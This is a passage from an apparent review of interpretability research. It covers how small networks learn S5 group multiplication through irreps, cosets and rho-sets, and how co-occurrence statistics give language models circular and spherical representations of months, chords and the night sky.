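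S₅ has seven irreps. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations made up of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, and the sign of a composition is the product of the signs. The standard irrep has four dimensions. Three equidistant points form a triangle in a plane, four form a tetrahedron in ordinary space, and five require a fourth dimension. Each permutation of the five points extends to one rotation or reflection of that four-dimensional space, and the standard irrep assigns the permutation the four-by-four matrix that describes it. Multiplying each matrix by its permutation's sign gives another four-dimensional irrep. The other three irreps have five, five and six dimensions.

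Most of the experiments use a network without attention. Each permutation is a separate token, with one learned vector for its use as x and another for its use as y. A single hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the earliest studies, receives both vectors, and the network gives each possible answer z the score

f(z | x, y) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe neuron i: its response lᵢ to each x, its response rᵢ to each y, and the weight uᵢ it gives to each answer. These networks show grokking, as did the networks that learned modular addition.

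### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that the networks multiply matrices. In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y) of an irrep ρ, multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and among the matrices of an irrep it is largest for the identity. The right answer, z = xy, produces the identity and so scores highest, although other answers tie with it if the irrep assigns the same matrix to different permutations, as the sign does. For a cyclic group the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

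In the standard irrep, the trace of a permutation is the number of places it leaves fixed, minus one. The score of z is therefore the number of places that z and xy send to the same destination, minus one. The score is 4 for the right answer, 2 for an answer that differs from it by one swap, and −1 for an answer that sends every place to a different destination than the right answer does.

In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard irreps explained 85 per cent of the variance in the scores. Keeping only this part of the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the matrices of the same two irreps. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, seven used the sign and two never fired. Entries of ρ(xy) explained only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activations,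 but removing this component raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, above the 4.8 of a network that gives every answer equal probability. Removing the components that depended on x or y alone made no difference to the loss.

This shows that the network's answers depend on ρ(xy), but it doesn't show how the network computes ρ(xy). A neuron that uses one irrep and carries any information about xy will have such a component, whether or not the network multiplies matrices. Wu and colleagues similarly criticize the account for treating the ReLU step as a black box.

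Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and concluded that it detects membership in cosets. The 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone form a subgroup, a subset that is itself a group. Composing each of them with the same permutation gives a coset, such as the set of all permutations that send place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such sets, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and knowing which of them contain a permutation is enough to identify it.

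A neuron can test whether xy sends 1 to 5 without computing the rest of xy. The permutation y sends 1 to some place, and x must then send that place to 5. The neuron assigns a value to each of the five places, which in one of Stander and colleagues' examples are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place that x sends to 5 and subtracts the value of the place where y sends 1. The total is zero exactly when these are the same place, and so when xy sends 1 to 5. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. When either neuron fires, it lowers the scores of the answers that send 1 to 5 relative to the others.

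The evidence for this came from the neurons' inputs, which took only a few distinct values. S₅ has 156 subgroups, few enough for the researchers to check every one. For most neurons in their 128 S₅ networks and 100 S₆ networks, they found a subgroup for which the neuron's input was almost constant on each coset. Removing the other neurons did not change the accuracy in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

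Stander and colleagues found no matrix multiplication in the network, apart from the multiplication of signs, which are single numbers. They argue that the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. For the standard irrep, the number of shared cosets is the number of places at which xy and z agree, so the two descriptions predict the same scores. A match between scores and traces therefore cannot show which description is correct.

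Stander and colleagues also intervened on the networks. Accuracy fell to zero when they reversed the sign of the responses to x alone or to y alone, but stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed both, as their coset account predicts. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which removes the need for paired neurons, made the already small loss much smaller. But Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, and each had an effect in the same direction. Those networks cannot use cosets because 53 is prime, so the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero. The interventions are therefore consistent with the coset account but give little reason to prefer it to other accounts.

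### A finite set of vectors

Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the central observations of Chughtai and colleagues and of Stander and colleagues are both correct and fit together. Chughtai and colleagues observed that a neuron's responses are a weighted sum of the entries of one irrep's matrices ρ(g), and Stander and colleagues observed that the responses are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of responses has both properties exactly when it has the form aᵀρ(g)b, where a is a fixed vector and b belongs to a finite set of vectors that the irrep permutes. Each vector in the set must also stay in place under some permutation besides the identity. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) still cites the two earlier studies as a reminder that experts disagree about what a model has learned.

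They call such a set a ρ-set. For the standard irrep of S₅, the smallest one consists of the five equidistant points. The researchers could read these sets directly from the weights. In a network trained on S₄, the permutations of four objects, the vectors lay at the corners of a tetrahedron. In a network trained on A₅, the 60 even permutations of five objects, they formed an icosahedron.

The ρ-set also determines how the neurons work together. If B is the set, the circuit computes

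f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors b and b′ in B. In the simplest case there is one neuron for each pair, or 25 for the standard irrep.

In one neuron, for example, b is point 5 and b′ is point 1. The matrix ρ(y) moves point 1 to wherever y sends it, and multiplying by aᵀ gives the resulting point's coordinate along the direction a. Similarly, bᵀρ(x)a is the coordinate of the point that x sends to 5. These coordinates are the values in Stander and colleagues' account, and their difference is zero when xy sends 1 to 5. The factor bᵀρ(z)b′ compares point 5 with the point to which z sends 1. With suitable scaling, it is 4/5 if z sends 1 to 5 and −1/5 if it does not. Because this factor has a minus sign in front, the neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends 1 to 5 when it fires, and slightly raises the scores of the others.

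The sum over all 25 neurons simplifies considerably. Let w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the permutation that remains after undoing x and y, and let v(q) be the coordinate of point q along a. Then the total is

f(z | x, y) = C − Σ ReLU(v(w(q)) − v(q)),

where the sum now runs over the five places q and C is a constant. If z is the right answer, w leaves every place alone and the sum is zero. If z is wrong and the five coordinates are all different, w sends at least one place to another with a higher value, so the score falls. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the right answer scores 8. An answer scores 6 if w swaps two places with neighbouring values, and 0 if it swaps the places with the highest and lowest values.

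The score depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer gets 8 for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, whereas its score from a single Pizza frequency varies. For any permutations g and h,

f(gzh | gx, yh) = f(z | x, y).

Since (gx)(yh) = g(xy)h, multiplying x on the left by g and y on the right by h multiplies the answer, xy, by the same elements on the same sides. This symmetry in each input separately is called bi-equivariance, and the trained networks learn it approximately although nothing enforces it.

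The neurons are transformed copies of one another, as in InceptionV1. We can arrange the 25 neurons in a five-by-five grid, with a row for each b and a column for each b′. Composing x with g permutes the rows, so each neuron receives the input that another neuron in its column received before. Composing y with h permutes the columns. The output weights move in the same way, so the circuit satisfies the condition W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)) that defined the symmetric vision circuits. There are five rows rather than 120 because 24 of the 120 permutations leave any given point fixed, just as line detectors need to cover only 180 degrees.

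Of the circuits researchers have found in networks trained on groups, this one most closely matches the vision circuits. It has separate neurons that are copies of a template, with symmetric weights on both sides, whereas the neurons for modular addition usually preserve only part of the symmetry. The formula also covers the whole circuit, while the InceptionV1 examples were selected for clarity. But the task itself imposes the symmetry, as it does in modular addition.

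The sign irrep has a smaller circuit, with only two neurons. Let s(x) be the sign of x. The neurons compute |s(x) − s(y)|, which is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ. The score for an answer z is s(z) × (1 − |s(x) − s(y)|), which is +1 if z has the right sign and −1 otherwise. This circuit is also equivariant in both inputs, but it cannot distinguish between the 60 permutations that share a sign.

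### Proofs of accuracy

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by asking whether it could help prove that a network is accurate. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a description of its ρ-sets and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If the description is wrong, the minimum is lower but still valid.

The program first builds an idealised network that follows the circuit formula exactly. This network is equivariant in both inputs, so the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of permutations, and the program only has to check one pair. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. For any pair where the margin exceeds this limit, the real network must also give the right answer.

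On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks. Most of the guarantees were close to either 100 per cent or zero, and the average was 50.4 per cent. A similar program that used only the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

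The threefold speedup is evidence for the explanation, because the program can skip most of the pairs only if the symmetry it relies on is nearly exact in the real weights. This is a stricter test than showing that a formula explains most of the variance, since the small error that remains can still change some answers. The speedup itself matters little in practice for a group this small.

The networks without a good guarantee were also accurate when run on every pair. The researchers found departures from the circuit in 45 of the 100 networks. In some, the direction a differed between neurons, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either fault invalidates the argument that the scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Networks in which a varied more tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution.

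All 100 networks still had the kind of neurons that the two earlier studies described. The networks differed in whether these neurons formed a complete and consistent family. Missing copies, like the gaps among InceptionV1's curve detectors, do not necessarily cause errors.

### Which irreps training selects

Chughtai and colleagues tested universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits from similar tasks. The strong form holds that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits, while the weak form holds that they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Across 50 training runs on S₅, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often, the other four-dimensional irrep and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and the six-dimensional one never. The number of irreps learned also varied between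 runs. The researchers concluded that the results support weak universality and contradict strong universality, so understanding one network is not enough to predict which features another will contain.

They had expected networks to prefer irreps with fewer dimensions and could not explain why the standard irrep was more common than the other four-dimensional one. The ρ-sets may explain this. The smallest set that the other irrep permutes contains ten vectors, the five points and their opposites, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Wu and colleagues found that the smaller an irrep's minimal ρ-set, the more often networks learn that irrep.

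He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, extend their analysis of modular addition to every finite group. They study a network with one hidden layer that squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU, trained on the complete composition table. Using an approximation of the loss that holds while the scores are small, they prove that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single non-trivial irrep and its complex conjugate, if the two differ.

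The theorem also predicts the form of each neuron's weights. In a four-dimensional irrep, a neuron could combine the 16 entries of ρ(x) in any way, but training reduces the 16 coefficients to a rank-one matrix, which is determined by two vectors, a and b. The response to x then has the form bᵀρ(x)a, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem also implies that the responses to x and y share the direction a, and that the other two vectors, one from each response, determine the output weights. It applies to each neuron separately, so it does not explain why the vectors b gather at five points or why all the neurons share one direction a. He and colleagues prove that the whole network answers correctly, but only for groups in which order does not matter. Their experiments suggest that it also does so for other groups.

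In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study the order in which a network learns the irreps. Their networks must compose k group elements. If the weights start close to zero, most neurons remain almost inactive while they align with whatever part of the task would reduce the error most. The neurons that align best then grow rapidly, the loss drops, and the process repeats with another irrep. The researchers prove that neurons align with one irrep at a time, but assume the alignment persists while the neurons grow.

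When each element is a separate token, this theory predicts a preference for irreps with fewer dimensions. For S₅, the priority of an n-dimensional irrep is proportional to n raised to the power −(k − 1)/2, where k is the number of inputs. A four-dimensional irrep therefore has half the priority of the one-dimensional sign irrep with two inputs, and 1/32 of it with six. Marchetti and colleagues see this as a form of the strong universality that Chughtai and colleagues looked for, and suggest that the preference was hard to detect because it is slight with only two inputs.

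He and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the final networks, where more neurons settled on higher-dimensional irreps, but their training conditions were different. They keep the length of each neuron's weights fixed, and random initial weights then contain more of the higher-dimensional irreps. In Marchetti and colleagues' networks, the weights start near zero and must first grow, which favors the irreps that reduce the error fastest. Predicting an arbitrary network's irreps with either theory therefore requires knowing how its training began.

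*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses the symmetry to predict before training where a network's input vectors will end up. The prediction concerns the space of lists of 120 numbers, one for each permutation. A projection onto part of this space respects composition on both the left and right only if it keeps or discards each irrep in full. The sign alone cannot identify a permutation, so the smallest suitable part has 16 dimensions and belongs to one of the two four-dimensional irreps.

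Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 steps to reach 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs. Networks restricted to the predicted 16 dimensions took 150 steps, and those restricted to 16 random dimensions could not fit their training data. Midway through the delay, the part of the ordinary networks' scores that followed the group structure consisted almost entirely of the sign irrep. This agrees with Chughtai and colleagues, who saw their main network learn the sign irrep after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard irrep after about 50,000.

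To test whether the predicted dimensions matter during ordinary training, Jeong and colleagues paused 20 networks after 5,000 steps and rotated their input vectors towards these dimensions. The networks then generalised 2.4 times sooner, compared with 1.1 times for an equally large rotation towards random dimensions. Of the two four-dimensional irreps, all 20 undisturbed networks learned the one that earlier studies had found. Jeong and colleagues do not know why, but the difference between 25 and 100 neurons is a plausible reason.

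### Deeper networks and transformers

Marchetti and colleagues show that with a single hidden layer, the number of neurons needed to compose a sequence of k elements exactly can grow exponentially with k. Deeper networks can avoid this growth by combining two elements at a time. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time, can do so in k steps with a fixed number of neurons, and a multilayer network can combine pairs in parallel in about log₂ k layers. The researchers construct weights for both and show that each irrep can pass through the layers separately. They have only partial evidence that training finds such solutions, and it comes from recurrent networks trained on a group in which order does not matter.

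The evidence from transformers is also less detailed. Chughtai and colleagues trained small transformers on seven groups, including S₅, S₆ and A₅. The irreps each transformer used explained at least 94 per cent of the variance in its input vectors, and the MLP activations again contained a component that depended on ρ(xy). Transformers learned fewer irreps than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Jeong and colleagues found that restricting the input vectors to the predicted dimensions also removed the delay in transformers with two to twelve layers. These experiments show that transformers use irreps for group composition, but they do not test for the grid of copied neurons that Wu and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer and no attention.

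*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) reports a symmetric geometry in models that read a sequence of permutations from A₅ and track their composition. In four of the models, a three-dimensional part of the internal state recorded which of 20 three-member cosets contained the current composition. The average states for the 20 cosets lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. Each new input permuted the cosets, and a rotation of the three-dimensional space closely reproduced that permutation. This part of the state also affected the models' answers. The paper reports related geometry in transformers, but it reflected simpler groups in which the order of composition does not matter.

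## Why do days and months form circles in language models?

Language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, in the right order, even though ordinary text does not force them to learn a symmetry as the group-composition tasks do. Most sentences that mention Tuesday or October require no calculation. The best-supported explanation is that the text already contains a circular pattern in how often these words appear near one another.

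### A search that did not use the calendar

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to look for features that need more than one dimension. An autoencoder can combine its directions only in non-negative amounts, so if a model places a concept on a circle, an autoencoder with only a few directions in that plane needs two at once to represent most points. Training penalises using many directions at once, so it favours a larger set, with one direction close to each part of the circle. These directions resemble a family of curve detectors, but the autoencoder produces the copies, rather than the model itself.

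Neighbouring directions in such a set are similar, so Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions by similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted them along their principal components. In GPT-2, three of the groups showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a ring. The days and months also formed rings in Mistral 7B. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

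Any group of activations can be plotted in two dimensions, so the researchers needed to test whether the feature is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or into parts that are never active together, as detectors for different breeds of dog might be. Neither split works for a circle. Knowing a point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two values, so the coordinates are not independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of seven points on a circle, so there is no direction in which most of the points are zero.

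Real activations are too noisy for a yes-or-no test of reducibility, so Engels and colleagues measured how far each group departs from the two reducible cases. The first measure is how much information one coordinate gives about the other, minimized over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fits in a thin straight band. They ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a combination of the two measures, and the days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the measures differently put the days 8th and the years 12th, but the months 105th.

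The researchers had already picked out these three groups by eye, so the ranks are better evidence that the tests work than that the circles exist. They do not know why they found so few other multidimensional features with a clear meaning. The tests are statistical and do not measure how the model uses a feature.

GPT-2 represents days and months in circles, but it answers arithmetic questions about them correctly only about as often as random guessing would. Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and it got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months. Guessing at random would get about 7 and 12 right.

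The flat circle is also a simplification. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the Mistral 7B features in three dimensions and found that the loops for days and months bend up and down in the third dimension. An explanation of the circles should also account for this bend.

### From word counts to circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive both the circle and the bend from co-occurrence statistics. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i in a body of text, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency of the pair i and j among all pairs of nearby words. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The researchers measure the departure from chance by

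Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ. Two words that appear together twice as often as chance score 0.67, and two that appear together half as often score −0.67.

Word embedding models such as word2vec, which predate transformers, learn one fixed vector for each word from these statistics alone. Karkada and others showed earlier that training makes the inner product of two words' vectors approximate Mᵢⱼ as closely as the number of dimensions allows, so M determines how the vectors lie relative to one another. To find the principal components of the twelve month vectors, one takes the part of M for the months, centres it by subtracting the average vector, and computes its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate for every month.

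Suppose that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the gap between two months, so that January and March are as strongly associated as May and July. The table is then circulant, like the idealised weights between curve detectors, and its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes. The cosine and sine at one frequency have the same eigenvalue, so they give each month two coordinates on the same scale, which place the months on a circle.

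Four seasons are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones, so that the first row of the table is (1, 0.2, −0.4, 0.2). The eigenvalue at frequency k is

1 + 0.4 cos(90°·k) − 0.4 cos(180°·k),

which gives 1, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.4 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Centring removes the constant mode at k = 0. The two eigenvalues of 1.4 belong to a cosine and a sine that go round once a year, and the 0.2 belongs to a pattern that changes sign from each season to the next. The seasons then have these coordinates:

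| Season | Cosine | Sine | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Spring | 0 | 0.84 | −0.22 |
| Summer | −0.84 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Autumn | 0 | −0.84 | −0.22 |

The first two columns form a circle and account for 2.8 of the total variance of 3.0. The third column makes the circle rise and fall twice, like the edge of a saddle.

Shift symmetry alone does not produce a dominant circle. If all pairs of different seasons were equally associated, with a first row of (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the table would still be circulant, but all three eigenvalues after centring would be 0.8. The seasons would lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which has no preferred plane and does not reflect their order. For four seasons, the once-a-year pair has the largest eigenvalue exactly when neighbours are more strongly associated than opposites. For the months, Karkada and colleagues found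 that the association falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. The eigenvalues then shrink as the frequency rises, so the slowest wave dominates and faster ones add smaller bends.

This accounts for the loops that Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions, since the third component of the month vectors is a wave that completes two cycles a year. Modell and colleagues had suggested instead that the curve bends because passing through more dimensions lets the next layer compute more functions of the month with a single linear map. That may be a benefit, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the vectors of word embedding models bend in the same way, and those models have no next layer.

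### Months in Wikipedia and in Gemma

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, limiting the vocabulary to the 25,000 most frequent words. They counted two words as appearing together if they were within 16 words of each other, and gave closer pairs more weight. The table for the months was nearly circulant, and the exponential curve fitted it well except on the diagonal, which pairs each month with itself. The resulting word vectors for the months formed a circle in calendar order. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, all 365 dates formed a loop with the predicted waves. Days of the week may differ in this respect, since *Spokes, not a Ring* reports that natural text does not systematically fill the gaps between them.

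May fits the circle worst, because most uses of "may" are the verb. The researchers left it out when they computed the principal components of the word vectors. A language model can use context to tell the two meanings apart. When the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month, May's distortion faded from layer to layer. It persisted when they gave the model only the month's name.

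Gemma's vectors for the months formed the predicted circle, and their inner products followed the predicted pattern. The theory predicts the size of the circle less accurately. Its simplest form assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues extended the proof to cover this case but still used the simpler version to estimate the curve. That version correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually got their absolute size wrong.

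In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of network, an autoencoder. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage of Wikipedia text, then trained the network to compress each record into fewer numbers and restore it. The months formed a circle in the principal components of the records, before any training, and again in the trained weights of a network that compressed each record to 1,000 numbers. Seasonal words lay near the months they accompany, so "December" in a passage helped the network restore "Christmas".

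The months formed a circle only when the autoencoder had to compress its input. With more room, their vectors moved apart until they were almost perpendicular, and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order at sizes where the months had lost theirs. An autoencoder only has to restore the words it received, so with enough room it doesn't need their associations. A language model has to predict words from their neighbours, so those associations remain useful at any size.

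### Removing the months' shared contexts

In the simplest version of the theory, the months form a circle because January often appears near February. To test this, Karkada and colleagues took the 144 entries of the table that relate one month to another and set them to the value expected by chance. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but they left the other 625 million or so entries unchanged. They then computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table.

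The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the associations that the researchers had deleted. The information must therefore have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often near "August". Each such word connects the months of its season, and the months' vectors all have to be consistent with hundreds of these words.

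In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect, the researchers recovered the months' order from a table containing only the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the associations between months. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen". The error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of seasonal words.

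The eigenvalue of a pattern grows with the number of words that share it, so changing 144 entries barely affects a pattern shared by much of the vocabulary. A model with 25,000 dimensions can reproduce every altered entry, but one with 1,000 keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, such as the time of year.

This makes the circle robust but the symmetry less exact. Moving every month forward by one is a well-defined action of Z₁₂, but it doesn't extend to the whole seasonal vocabulary, because Christmas has no counterpart in each of the other months. Karkada and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that seasonal words are spread evenly over the year. Real seasonal words need only be spread widely enough to keep the months in order.

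### Years do not wrap around

The same statistics can produce a smooth curve even when no group acts. The years from 1700 to 2020 don't wrap around, so shifting each year forward by one moves 2020 out of the range. If the association between two years depends only on the gap between them, the matrix of associations is Toeplitz rather than circulant, like the matrix of inner products of ALBERT's position vectors.

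Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential decline. The eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range. The leading components change slowly from one end to the other and trace an open loop, while the later ones add ripples. Wikipedia word vectors and Gemma's internal states for the years both had this shape. A linear map can recover the year from the components, and each faster wave makes the result more precise.

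The curve for years in Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles cover the wars that those years differ from their neighbours. Gemma processes a year digit by digit, so its states for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than expected for years a century or more apart. Neither the asymmetry in the data nor the input format would have these effects if the model had an exact internal rule for moving from one year to the next.

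### Chords and the general theorem

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extends the argument to any finite group and to continuous groups such as the rotations of a sphere. Its central assumption is that applying a group element g to both words leaves their association unchanged: M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y). If v is an eigenvector of M, then using g to rearrange the words turns v into an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The group therefore maps the eigenvectors of each eigenvalue among themselves, so they form a representation of the group, which splits into irreps. The coordinates of the words are entries of the irreps' matrices. Networks trained on group operations also learn such entries, but in their case the group comes from the task rather than from word counts.

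For the months, the study used a smaller sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words. Replacing each entry of the table by the average for all pairs of months with the same gap preserved 87 per cent of the variance, so the symmetry is good but not exact. The first four components formed two circles. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second, where the theory predicts 30 and 60. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual month vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months. Without filtering out the verb "may", it was 0.90. The two eigenvalues for the once-a-year wave, which would be equal in a perfectly symmetric table, were 2.17 and 1.59, so the ring is about 17 per cent wider in one direction than in the other.

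Chords provide a test in which the order of operations matters. Western music has 24 major and minor triads, one of each kind for each of the twelve notes. Transposition moves all the notes of a chord up by the same interval. Inversion reflects them, which turns a major chord into a minor one. For example, if notes are numbered in semitones from C, the reflection that sends each note n to 7 − n turns C major (0, 4, 7) into C minor (7, 3, 0). Transposing and then inverting usually gives a different chord from inverting and then transposing. Together these operations form a group of 24 elements, and for any two chords, exactly one element turns the first into the second.

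The researchers made a table of how often chords appear close together in 371 Bach chorales. Full symmetry under transposition and inversion accounted for 82.2 per cent of the variance in the table with 19 free numbers, while transposition alone accounted for 83.0 per cent with 26. Adding inversion therefore reduced the variance explained by only 0.8 percentage points. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much. When the researchers used part of the chorales to predict the rest, the symmetric table did well with about 12 chorales. The unconstrained table needed around 50 to match it, but eventually did slightly better.

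The theorem predicts that the major chords and the minor chords lie on two circles of equal size in the same plane. The average similarity between prediction and data was 0.98 in the leading plane and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two. In the leading plane, transposing by one semitone turns the circle by 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, so it turns the circle by 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane shows the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The symmetry determines which circles are possible, but which of them is largest depends on the music. The slowest wave gives the largest circle in text about the calendar, but not in Bach, because chords a semitone apart seldom follow each other.

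The same two circles appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, with an average similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. The researchers estimated the predicted curve from the transformer's own activations, so the result shows that its geometry is nearly symmetric, but not that Bach's chord statistics caused the symmetry.

### The night sky

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map of the sky in seven open-weight models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They asked the models what lies near each object, without mentioning coordinates. They then fitted a linear map from the eight leading principal components to the objects' positions, testing it on each object after leaving that object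 out of the fit. In the best cases, the map explained 65 to 85 per cent of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. Only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, performed poorly.

They concluded that the models represent the sky as a sphere. They ruled out a flat star chart, which would have to cut the sky along some line, and found no sign that the models place objects by their distance from Earth. They then asked whether co-occurrence could explain the spherical representation.

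*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* predicts that it can, but with a more complicated shape than a plain sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them, rotating the sky leaves the table of associations unchanged. The table's eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sines and cosines on a sphere. They come in sets, and a rotation mixes members only within each set. The first set has three members, the coordinates x, y and z, and plotting these alone gives a plain sphere. The next set has five members, such as xy and x² − y², and the one after that has seven. The theory predicts that all of them appear, in order of decreasing size, so the sphere should bend into further dimensions, as the circle of months does.

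The researchers reanalysed the published activations and found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components mostly belonged to the first set, the next four to the second, and the third set followed. The first set spread over four components because one of them mainly separated stars from constellations. The average similarity to the predicted positions was 0.92 for the first set and 0.73 for the second, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after shuffling the objects. The correction means that a sphere describes only the largest part of the arrangement, but one can still read an object's position from the model.

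The evidence that text is the source is thinner here than for the months. The researchers selected four of 24 old astronomy books, choosing ones in which objects close together in the sky tended to appear close together in the text. The word vectors from these four, for 39 objects, had an average similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, against 0.22 by chance. But the selection favoured books with at least some of this pattern, and the general Wikipedia sample showed none of it. The result therefore establishes that star guides can carry the geometry of the sky. In a simulation, the vectors became as accurate as Mistral Large 2's when the amount of text was 32 to 64 times that of the four guides. That is roughly 4 to 8 million words, which a large model could plausibly have been trained on.

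The prompts also contribute to the sphere. On general prompts about an object's age, discovery or brightness, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found almost no trace of it in the eight leading components. A prompt that asks for a neighbouring object makes the model prepare a name, and objects in the same part of the sky have similar candidate neighbours. The sphere also doesn't seem to be how models store positions. When asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason, gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70 per cent of the objects within one degree, although its sphere was the poorest of the seven.

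### Symmetric data without symmetric computation

A word embedding model has no attention, MLP or sequence of layers. Karkada and colleagues computed their vectors directly from the table of counts, without training a network, and the months still formed a circle. A model that has learned which words go together should therefore have a circle of months whether or not any later layer rotates it or reads it symmetrically. GPT-2 may be an example, since it has clear circles but fails at calendar questions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes a model that has the circles but adds months as ordinary numbers.

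Someone who expects language models to resemble InceptionV1 can reply that its curve detectors probably also come from symmetric data, since photographs contain curves at every angle. If so, the symmetric data behind the months doesn't count against the analogy, but suggests a common cause. The evidence for equivariance in InceptionV1 was the weights between the families of features, not the origin of the symmetry, and word counts don't show whether a transformer has similar weights.

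Even word2vec has a trace of these symmetric weights. It learns a second vector for each word, used when the word appears as a neighbour of other words, and the product of the two sets of vectors approximates M. The weight connecting one month to another therefore depends mainly on the gap between them, which is the condition the vision circuits satisfy. Word2vec's symmetric weights only store associations between words, though, whereas InceptionV1's weights build new features from earlier ones.

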